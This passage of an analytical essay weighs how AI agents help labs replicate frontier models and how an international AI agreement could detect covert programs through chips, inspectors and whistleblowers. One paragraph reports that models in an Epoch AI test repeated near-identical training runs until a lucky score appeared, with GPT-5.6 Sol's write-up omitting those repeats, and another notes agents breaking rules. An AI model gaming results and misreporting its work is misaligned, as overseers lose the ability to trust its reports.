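These models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved greatly since. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 newer models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access, and their only hint was that a better method existed.

The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 41 percent of the gap in one day and 82 percent in just under nine days, reaching 2,726 steps. Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K3 52 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 36 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 percent. Small differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, or 8 percent of the gap,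 and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model.

The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the newer agents had days instead of hours and were trying to close a gap produced by many improvements rather than reproduce one improvement at a time. Still, Fable 5 got most of the way to the human record without any description of the method, while o3-mini couldn't recover half of a single improvement even when given the pseudocode.

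The newer agents did have hints of a kind, though. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and everything that worked resembled published work, some of which the models had probably read in training. Every agent also knew the result was possible, so the test doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

The models mostly had similar ideas but differed in how well they ran experiments. Weaker ones abandoned a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and went back to failed ideas after changing something else. The Glasgow physicists had to learn similar persistence from the Russians before they could measure their sapphires. So the best agents now supply some of the judgment that a follower would otherwise have to hire people for.

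An earlier experiment, from May, came closer to comparing following with discovering. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent could read other contestants' public work. They ran about 10,000 trials, and both beat the human record at the time. The better one needed 2,930 steps, down from 2,990. In a separate round, the agents could use only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline. That rule was stricter than real discovery, since human researchers also recombine old ideas. But the result suggests that these agents were much better at using other people's ideas than at coming up with new ones.

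### Hints that fail to help

*InnovatorBench* (2025) compares a model's performance on a set of AI research tasks with and without the correct solution. With the solution, the model did better at designing rewards and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), where it would otherwise have had to explore. It did worse at building and filtering datasets, because it tried to copy the solution exactly and couldn't write the code well enough.

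A hint can also help one follower and not another. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested several hints on three Claude models doing experimental science. One hint made the strongest model's predictions 1.4 times better on a common measure of error but had no detectable effect on the two weaker models. Another hint helped none of them. A third improved all three models' predictions by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, but the researchers wrote it after seeing how agents handled the test problems. A real follower seldom gets a hint tailored to its mistakes, except perhaps from an experienced colleague.

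A hint can help far more when the work is simple once someone knows what to do, which is rarely true of training a large model. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent has to get lamps made in a simulation. Its average output rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps when it had advice about where to buy parts, who could wire them and what to use as stands.

### Rediscovering a real method

Speedruns reward many small improvements, but followers often want a particular new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and was told to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

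Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have got that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

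Two newer models, both apparently trained on the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task.

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol and might have scored higher without having read anything, so the difference between the older and newer models doesn't isolate the value of the hint. Remembering a paper is also different from having it at hand. Owen and Bye therefore also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still failed to match the published result. This comparison is fairer because the model stayed the same, though it involves only one model and one paper. In terms of the earlier worked example, the paper removed most of the searching, but Fable 5 still failed at the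 building.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) offers contrary evidence on building. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A companion article, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says the agents lacked creativity and judgment.

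The two studies are compatible, because writing a program that runs is easier than reproducing the published improvement from a delicate training method. Two papers and a single technique are very little evidence.

### A software rewrite

Rewriting an existing program in another language is following with almost perfect hints. The old code specifies what the new code must do, and the old tests show whether it does. By 2026, AI agents could rewrite a very large program this way.

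Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he supervised Claude as it translated the program's 535,496 lines from the languages Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two further copies checked each change for mistakes. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks, also worked on the new version because they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Willison (2026) reports that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and that Anthropic has used the new version in its own coding product since June.

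Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a year. If the team had four engineers, that is 48 person-months, whereas Sumner spent 11 days, or about a third of a person-month. Sumner works for Anthropic, and nobody tested the estimate by having four engineers do the same job. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, AI replaced more than 90 percent of the labor.

Sumner had far more to go on than someone trying to reproduce a frontier model would. The leading AI companies don't publish their training code, and no set of tests can detect a bad data mixture. An engineer can find a bad line of translated code in minutes, but a bad choice in training may show up only after weeks on thousands of chips, and even then be mistaken for bad luck. Sumner was also highly expert, having written the first version of Bun alone. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that one expert can direct an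 enormous amount of routine programming, but it is little evidence about whether the work can be done without an expert.

Still, a lot of frontier work is programming. Hints do little for the engineers who write and repair training software, but AI could replace much of their labor. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, without human help and from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI already had the tools, the data and the pretrained model, which a follower would have to build or obtain first.

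### Following and discovering with AI labor

Whether AI labor shrinks following teams more than discovering ones depends on which part of the work it does better. In the earlier worked example, a discoverer searched 20 approaches and a follower searched three, and each then needed 60 person-months to build the system. The table shows how much human labor would remain if AI took over different shares of the work, using invented figures for those shares.

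| AI takes over | Discoverer (person-months) | Follower (person-months) | Follower as a share of discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 123 | 72 | 59% |
| Half of searching, 90% of building | 37.5 | 12 | 32% |
| 90% of both | 12.3 | 7.2 | 59% |
| 90% of searching, half of building | 36.3 | 31.2 | 86% |

In the second row, a one-year project would need one person instead of six to follow, and about three instead of ten to discover. If AI does both kinds of work equally well, the two teams shrink by the same proportion. If it becomes better at searching than at building, knowing the answer in advance will hardly matter.

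Most of the evidence so far favors the second row. Agents have done best where someone else had supplied the ideas or a specification, as in the Bun rewrite and the May speedrun, and worst where they had to be original. A follower can also check an agent's work more easily than a discoverer can. Both models in Epoch AI's test repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs. A follower who knows what score the original system achieved, and roughly how, is less likely to be misled by such a result than a discoverer with nothing to compare it to.

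The case that AI reduces the number of people needed for following and discovering equally rests mainly on what the leading companies report about themselves. OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. These companies work at the frontier, so AI must already be doing a lot of discoverers' work. Agent-workdays measure effort, though, and a day of agent work may save much less than a day of a researcher's time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is discovery. But a mathematician can check a proof without running a month-long experiment, so AI may take longer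 to become as useful for discovering training methods.

AI labor doesn't remove the need for chips in either case. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, compared what agents and people achieve in the speedrun for the same money. It estimated that each 1 percent improvement takes about $2,500 of human labor. The agents, which included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were better value than people for at most the first $3,000 of spending, then ran out of useful ideas. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its agents used chips wastefully. A discoverer has to run more trials than a follower, so it would need more compute for experiments even if AI shrank both teams equally.

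At present, AI labor probably shrinks the teams that follow more than the teams that discover, at least when the followers have detailed hints. That could change quickly, because the agents' main weakness is originality and Fable 5's speedrun shows how far a model can get by recombining known ideas. AI has reduced the number of people needed much more than the expertise they need, because someone still has to recognize when agents break the rules or get stuck on one method. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times during the May experiment, mostly to check on the agents but also to deal with these problems.

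### Access to the strongest models

A follower can replace staff only with models it can use, and the leaders can use their own models before anyone else. Sumner used a version of Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to keep Fable 5 from the public, and that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners. Fable 5 later returned with extra safeguards. Mercor, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5's score for diagnosing software faults had dropped from 70 to 50 percent, while its performance on general office-style tasks had barely changed.

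Such delays are often short. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra to some organizations first and planned to offer it to all paying users within days. But a leader with exclusive use of a stronger model can speed up its own research in the meantime, which partly offsets the follower's advantage.

A follower without access to American models would have to use weaker ones. In Prime Intellect's August test, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came well behind Fable 5 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a follower can run those on its own chips without anyone's permission.

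## Whether a covert program would only need to follow

The teams described so far usually had a leader a few months or years ahead of them, but a covert program under an agreement might not. Such a program can follow only as far as the frontier, meaning the most capable systems anyone has built, so the ease of following matters to an agreement only if the agreement forbids something that already exists.

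### Below, at or above the frontier

Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. When the agreement takes effect, the leading companies are at level 6, and a state that intends to cheat is at level 4 and wants to reach level 8. In the earlier worked example, a follower with a good hint needed 72 person-months, while a discoverer who saw an even chance that none of its ideas would work needed 243 for each success. If those figures apply to each level, the state needs 144 person-months to follow the leaders to level 6 and another 486 to discover levels 7 and 8. The agreement's limit doesn't change the total of 630 person-months, but it determines how much of the work is illegal.

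| Highest level allowed | Legal work (person-months) | Illegal following | Illegal discovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, below the frontier | 0 | 144 | 486 |
| 6, at the frontier | 144 | 0 | 486 |
| 7, above the frontier | 387 | 0 | 243 |

If the limit is below the frontier, the state can break it just by following. Level 5 takes 72 person-months, or six people for a year, and a state that is satisfied with level 6 never has to discover anything. If the limit is at the frontier, the state can catch up legally, but its first illegal step is a discovery that takes about 20 people for a year. If the limit is above the frontier, the state has to follow to level 6 and then discover level 7 before it can break the agreement.

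Although a very small team can break a low limit, these figures don't necessarily favor a high one, because a team that small only gets what the leaders already have. If the real danger begins at level 8, inspectors have 630 person-months of illegal work to find under a low limit, but only 243 under a high one.

A high limit also leaves a cheating state less to discover on its own. If the leaders legally reach level 7 first, the state can follow them there with 72 person-months of work and then has only one discovery left to make.

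### Where the proposals set their limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on AI training that is below the frontier. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the four researchers work, published the draft agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

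DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have banned repeating the training of a model that was already ten months old. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³, so a company could still train a model of that size with permission. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

A limit on operations doesn't hold capability still, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the time until a model fell below the limit would be

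Years = ln(C / L) / ln 3

where C is the computation the model needs today and L is the limit. A model as good as R1 would fall below 10²⁴ after about 15 months. After about five and a half years it would fall below 10²², where nobody would be monitoring.

This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once. They also fear that someone will find a completely different approach that needs far fewer chips.

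The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴. A legal cluster is therefore nearly useless for a banned training run but adequate for many small experiments. Barnett's finding that innovations have been developed on even fewer chips suggests that a patient discoverer could do a lot with such a cluster.

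Other proposals set the limit higher. Scher and colleagues mention a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A treaty that forbade only superintelligence would set the limit far above any AI that existed then.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a limit on AI capability that changes over time. The group, which earlier wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year account of what governments should do. In it, the United States and China bring the world's AI chips into data centers that both can inspect, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, the two countries jointly raise a ceiling on capability from the early 2030s and stop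 in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

Plan A would let a covert program follow others to much of what it would otherwise have to discover. Each time the ceiling rose, the permitted companies would build something new and so prove it was possible. Once they stopped, a program that had kept up would have only the step to superintelligence left to discover.

It isn't clear how governments would decide where the ceiling should be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. It points to an episode in which the American and Chinese presidents shout and bargain until they agree on a ban. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even unstructured bargaining would improve on the present.

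The AI Futures Project also describes a complete shutdown of large-scale AI research, which it calls Plan S. The limit on capability would then be the frontier at the time of the shutdown, because companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't train better ones.

### What happens to hints during a halt

If a complete halt stops the leaders from building better models, followers get no new proof that a better model can be built, no stronger model to distill and no papers about how it works.

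Hints that were public before a halt would stay public. Governments can't recall a widely downloaded paper or the weights of an open model, and people would still know that a capability is possible. The draft agreement and Plan A both let people keep using existing AI, so a covert program could keep distilling it through ordinary customer accounts. In these respects, a program that began five years into a halt could follow about as easily as one that began on the first day.

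Tacit knowledge is less durable. A long halt might erode it in people who have trained the largest models, as MacKenzie and Spinardi thought could happen to the skills of bomb designers. That would take many years, and at first a halt might make following easier, because it would put many experienced researchers out of work.

Permitted research could also leak. The draft agreement would allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and some of the methods might help to train general ones. Plan A permits much more research and would publish nearly all of it, which the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Outsiders could see the code and the experiments, but not the finished models' weights. The group very roughly guesses that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to covert projects under this policy. It guesses that 47 percent would leak if researchers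 worked inside a secure area and released only edited reports, and 14 percent if they could not leave the area or send any information out. The group still prefers full publication because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects and thinks outside experts would catch more mistakes.

The scenario shows how a leak might happen. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from relatively little data. The results are public, and after a long argument both countries ban the technique. By then anyone running a covert program has read about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's concession that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to such programs.

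The ban itself might be a useful hint, because it would confirm that regulators on both sides thought the technique was powerful. Soviet readers could draw similar conclusions from what the Smyth Report left out. A list of approved methods, which Scher and colleagues suggest for medium-sized training runs, would reveal less, since it wouldn't distinguish dangerous methods from ones that nobody had tried.

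### How many chips a covert project might have

In one branch of Plan A, China secretly keeps the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the covert project has 0.25 percent of them.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated how many chips China could divert if it started a year before the deal and did it competently. The estimate ranges from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before accounting for detection. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5 percent, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents, so the covert project in the scenario is relatively small.

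A covert project could plausibly obtain half a million chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000. But hiding chips from American export officials is easier than hiding them from an agreement's inspectors, who could compare sales records with what they found in each data center and look for unexplained electricity use. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's records, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The covert project would have to hide nearly half that much hardware, probably at several sites.

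A state would need far fewer than 500,000 H100s to repeat old work. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips could perform all the operations in R1's training in less than six hours. If an agreement set its limit below R1, a state with that many chips could break the limit many times over. It would then be short of computing power only if it tried to reach or pass a much later frontier.

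### How fast it could go

A reader of the scenario noticed that the covert project seemed to need until about 2043 to match the best human experts and until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. In the branch where nobody slows down, the leading companies reach superintelligence in 2031, a year after the deal would have taken full effect. The reader asked why the covert project should need more than ten years to do one year of the companies' work, especially when it could read nearly all the permitted research.

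In the discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project answered that progress depends heavily on computing power and that the covert project would have very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, 200 times what the covert project has. If progress were proportional to computing power, the missing year of progress would take 200 years. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the estimate of fourteen years roughly matches progress that rises with the square root of computing power. The group's own model is more complicated and has to allow for leaks, but this comparison at least shows that the slow pace doesn't depend on an extreme assumption about chips.

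The estimate can't be used to work out how many people the project would need, because the group explains the pace by the number of chips. The number of people also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If a permitted model is good at AI research, a covert program can use it in place of researchers it would otherwise recruit. Under Plan A, publicly released models are supposed to be bad at AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate such research, because once it can, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI agents already do a lot of the engineering, so an agreement signed now would be late in this respect.

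### Whether to restrict algorithms or chips

Plan A slows progress in algorithms much more than it slows growth in computing power, because a covert program can copy algorithms but not chips. If the permitted companies became ten times as effective by building ten times as many data centers, the covert program would fall ten times further behind. If they did it by inventing better methods, and the covert program got all of them, the gap would stay the same.

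Some methods are harder to copy than others. A short paper can describe a new architecture but can't contain a huge collection of training problems, and software designed for one kind of chip may be useless on another. Plan A would have regulators steer companies toward methods that spread slowly. Methods that work only at large scale, like those Josephson identified, would also have limited use for a program with few chips.

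Several critics would restrict chips instead. One of them, in the AI Futures Project discussion, doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would have to judge thousands of ambiguous papers and companies willing to skirt the rules would gain an advantage. The critic proposed dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again might take 10 to 20 years.

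The author who replied thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects, because 100,000 hidden AI chips would matter a great deal in a world with few others. By 2040, such a project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030, and might be only a few years from automating AI research.

That would still be slow, at an improvement of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, compared with the threefold rate in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. Because legal research would have stopped, a project in this position would have nobody to follow and would have to make every discovery with its own staff and chips.

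The critic also put the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 percent, and said that most chips break after about five years of use. That seems a serious problem for a project that can't buy replacements, although a state could store spares before the agreement began. The author admitted that it wasn't obvious which plan would work better.

Both plans could fail if someone discovered a way to train very capable AI on modest hardware. If the method became public, a covert program would again be following rather than discovering, and having few chips would no longer hold it back. Other critics therefore want to restrict what researchers may tell one another. One Plan A author was open to this but thought it would also make public debate about the risks less informed.

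### Laggards catch up to the limit

The reader who asked about the covert project's pace also objected that a pause would stop the leaders but not necessarily the companies behind them. If the United States agreed that nobody could build anything stronger than Anthropic's Claude Mythos, China could still build its own equivalent without breaking the rule. Published research would prevent anyone from gaining a new lead. If the deal collapsed, dozens of companies around the world might be ready to build superintelligence, instead of just Anthropic or OpenAI.

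The AI Futures Project denied that the United States would have used up its whole lead. It replied that by 2040, governments in the scenario have lie detectors and better ways to inspect data centers, so they are very confident that no covert project exists. It added that a covert project of that size would probably be discovered even without the new technology, though it was less sure of this.

This answers the fear that China would secretly get ahead, but not the objection that it would openly catch up. Letting China catch up openly is mostly intentional. Astral Codex Ten argues that this gives China a reason to sign, because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The AI Futures Project also thinks that having advanced companies in several countries would make it harder for any one company or government to dominate the rest.

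The American lead is short. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, while *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the lead at about eight months. Even a one-year halt at the frontier would probably eliminate it. How much that matters depends on how quickly AI would otherwise have advanced. One of the scenario's authors replied to the critique that a gap of only a few months could be fatal to the country behind. If so, giving up such a lead is a large concession.

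Catching up would also change who could break the agreement. After several years at the limit, companies in many countries would employ people who had trained models at that level, so there would be more experts to track. A state that then decided to cheat would already have an experienced team, though it would have to discover the next advance itself.

A limit below the frontier avoids some of this, because laggards can't legally train models as good as the leaders' best. But the leaders could keep running the stronger models they trained before the halt, so China might refuse to sign. The reader who raised the objection expected China to demand parity. If China signed anyway and secretly tried to close the gap, it would only be following until it caught up, and it would have public hints and far more chips than it needed.

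## What monitoring people could detect of a program that follows

Inspectors could look for such a program through the people who work on it as well as through its chips. Their chances of finding it depend on how many people know about it and whether the inspectors already know who those people are. When following is easier, fewer people need to know about the program, and inspectors are less likely to know who they are.

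### The proposed measures

Scher's June 2026 catalog lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Eight target covert projects, and most of those rely on someone talking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protection and four include interviews and human intelligence sources, but only two would keep track of where researchers work.

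Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese interviewers would question researchers who used to do work it bans or who work in related fields. They would look for admissions and for stories that don't match. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which might discourage a confession. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that people who have agreed to lie may struggle to do it convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but the paper doesn't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Scher includes polygraphs near the bottom of a list of ways to detect covert projects, and says that even an unreliable signal could prompt a closer look.

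Employment records would show whether a known expert has a job that accounts for their time. The closest precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Auditors would also work inside former AI companies and organizations whose legal research resembles the banned kind. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at a former AI company could notice missing staff or computing time, but would not detect a program unconnected to the company.

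To encourage whistleblowers, the draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families, cancels any contract that forbids them to report a violation, and offers them asylum. Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money may not be the main motive, though. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers it studied had acted for apparently moral reasons. A program's staff might therefore report it if they think their work is dangerous, but the state may have chosen people who believe in it. The typical whistleblower in those cases was also doing well in a large organization, so the finding may not apply to a team of a dozen.

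Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that employers regularly send staff to a building that the inspectors control, where everyone stays for the same length of time so that nobody can tell who talked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) looks at how an auditor could act on reports without exposing their senders. One classic technique is randomized response, in which people sometimes answer at random, so a single report proves little about its sender. Neither idea helps much with a small covert team. A hidden laboratory won't send its staff to meet inspectors, and if an inspection follows a tip, the managers of an 11-person team have only 11 people to suspect.

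National intelligence services don't need the other side's cooperation. Scher separates watching people and organizations already thought likely to cheat from the harder task of searching for ones nobody has suspected. The largest cyber-espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff, including hackers and human intelligence agents, according to AI Frontiers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but create so much noise and disinformation that human sources will become more important. It also warns that the other side's counterintelligence officers may use AI to predict where spies will meet their sources.

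A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, for which the host country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft agreement allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country. Each would need consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to short-notice inspections, which the host cannot veto, but no member has ever used it.

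### Whom to watch

Scher and colleagues give several estimates of how many people governments might have to track, and the largest is many thousands of times the smallest.

| Group | Approximate size | Work it describes best |
|---|---|---|
| People David Luan would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | Discovering |
| Researchers critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Discovering |
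| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | Discovering and fast following |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Following with published methods |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Repeating old work with good tools |

The last column is a judgment, since Scher and colleagues don't divide the groups this way. The smallest figure comes from a 2025 interview they cite, in which Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said that fewer than 150 people could be relied on to build a frontier model if someone gave them an enormous computing budget. That figure covers only people trusted to spend a huge budget well at the frontier. A state that wants an older model and can afford some failed runs could choose from many more people.

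Scher and colleagues based the estimate of 5,000 on the contributor lists for six models, which total 2,708 and include 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. They then allowed for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish such lists. Half of the six models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which were mostly following at the time, so the estimate already includes many experienced followers. It leaves out people who could follow but don't work at a leading company, such as the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2.

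Most people who could rebuild a model from published papers probably come from the same research community as the 70,000 conference attendees, but that figure is a poor guide to how many there are. It includes many students and theorists who have never trained a large model, and it leaves out engineers who are good at running thousands of chips but don't go to research conferences.

Watching more people is practical up to a point. If an interviewer can see two people a day for 200 days a year, interviewing 5,000 people annually would take 13 interviewers, 70,000 would take 175, and ten million would take 25,000.

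False alarms are a more serious problem. If interviews wrongly raised suspicion about 1 percent of honest people, inspectors would have 50 false leads from the 5,000 and 700 from the 70,000. With only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, they would need other evidence to decide which leads to pursue. A longer list would also expose more innocent people to surveillance, and Scher warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression.

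### Fewer people who could talk

The first effect of easier following is that fewer people know the secret. If each of n people has the same chance p of exposing the program, and each acts independently, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p for a covert AI program. The table uses 1 percent as an illustration, with a lower and a higher value for comparison. Meta's core team for OPT-175B had 11 people, OpenAI's core team for GPT-3 had 25, and 150 is Luan's upper limit.

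| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1% | 10% | 43% |
| 25 | 2% | 22% | 72% |
| 150 | 14% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If each person has a 1 percent chance of talking, cutting the team from 150 people to 11 reduces the chance of detection from probable to one in ten. But each person's chance of talking matters as much as the size of the team. Eleven people who each have a 5 percent chance of talking are more likely to expose a program than 150 who each have a 0.1 percent chance. A small team is also easier for the state to vet and watch, so each member is probably less likely to talk.

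The Manhattan Project gives a very rough check on the 1 percent. It was one of the most tightly guarded programs in American history, yet it produced more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. That is about 1.2 for every 100 people employed at the peak. The rate per person must have been lower, because turnover meant that more people worked on the project in total than at its peak. An investigation by the project's own security officers is also not the same as evidence reaching a foreign government. Leaks vary in severity too, and Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall did far more damage than a typical loose remark.

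People in a covert program wouldn't act independently either. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the state's security is so good that nobody talks, and that otherwise each person has a 2 percent chance of exposing the program. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, and the chance of detecting a program of 11 people is still about 10 percent. For 1,000 people, however, the chance of detection falls from near certainty to 50 percent. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of catching a large program, but it may be about right for a small one.

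The risk of exposure also depends on how long people work on the program. If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing it every year, the risk depends on the total labor. Twenty people working for six months and five working for two years both amount to ten person-years, so both carry about a 10 percent chance of exposure. On that assumption, making the team smaller and slower doesn't reduce the risk, but making following easier does, because it reduces the total labor. In the earlier worked example, following took 72 person-months and each successful discovery took 243, which correspond to a 6 percent and an 18 percent chance of exposure.

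### People who are not on any list

Second, a follower may not need anyone the inspectors are tracking. If so, the inspectors would learn nothing about the program from employment records, even if it had hundreds of staff.

Suppose inspectors track 5,000 experts, and a program picks 11 people at random from everyone able to do its work. If the work is discovery, and 90 percent of the people able to do it are on the inspectors' list, the chance that none of the 11 is on the list is practically zero. If the work is following, and 70,000 people can do it, including the 5,000, the chance is 44 percent. If a million people can do it, the chance is 95 percent. Assuming random recruitment favors the inspectors, since a state would have every reason to prefer people whom nobody was watching.

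This weakness is mostly a worry about the future. Employment records from the obvious companies would probably have covered most of the people known to have matched GPT-3 or o1. The weakness would become serious if better software and AI agents let people with ordinary engineering experience do the same work, or if an agreement set its limit so low that well-known methods were enough to break it.

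The two effects need different remedies. Better protection for whistleblowers raises p and helps against a small team whether or not its members are famous. A longer list of experts helps only against the second effect, and it requires more interviews and produces more false leads.

### Who else would know

A count of researchers leaves out most of the people who would see evidence of a program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists those who might know about a hidden data center: the officials who ordered it, the people who design, build, guard and maintain it, the suppliers of its chips and power, and the staff who handle its purchases, finances and contracts.

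If 139 support workers joined a core team of 11, and each of the 150 people had a 1 percent chance of exposing the program, the chance of detection would rise from 10 to 78 percent. But an electrician usually knows less than a researcher and may see nothing worth reporting. If each support worker had a 0.2 percent chance instead, the total would be 32 percent, still three times the chance from the core team alone.

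Support workers can be useful informants without understanding AI. A room full of undeclared chips breaks the draft agreement regardless of what the chips compute, so a technician who reports one gives inspectors enough to identify a violation.

How much this helps depends on the size of the installation, and a program that follows can use a small one. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform all the operations in DeepSeek-R1's training in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that at 1,000 the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. They also point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

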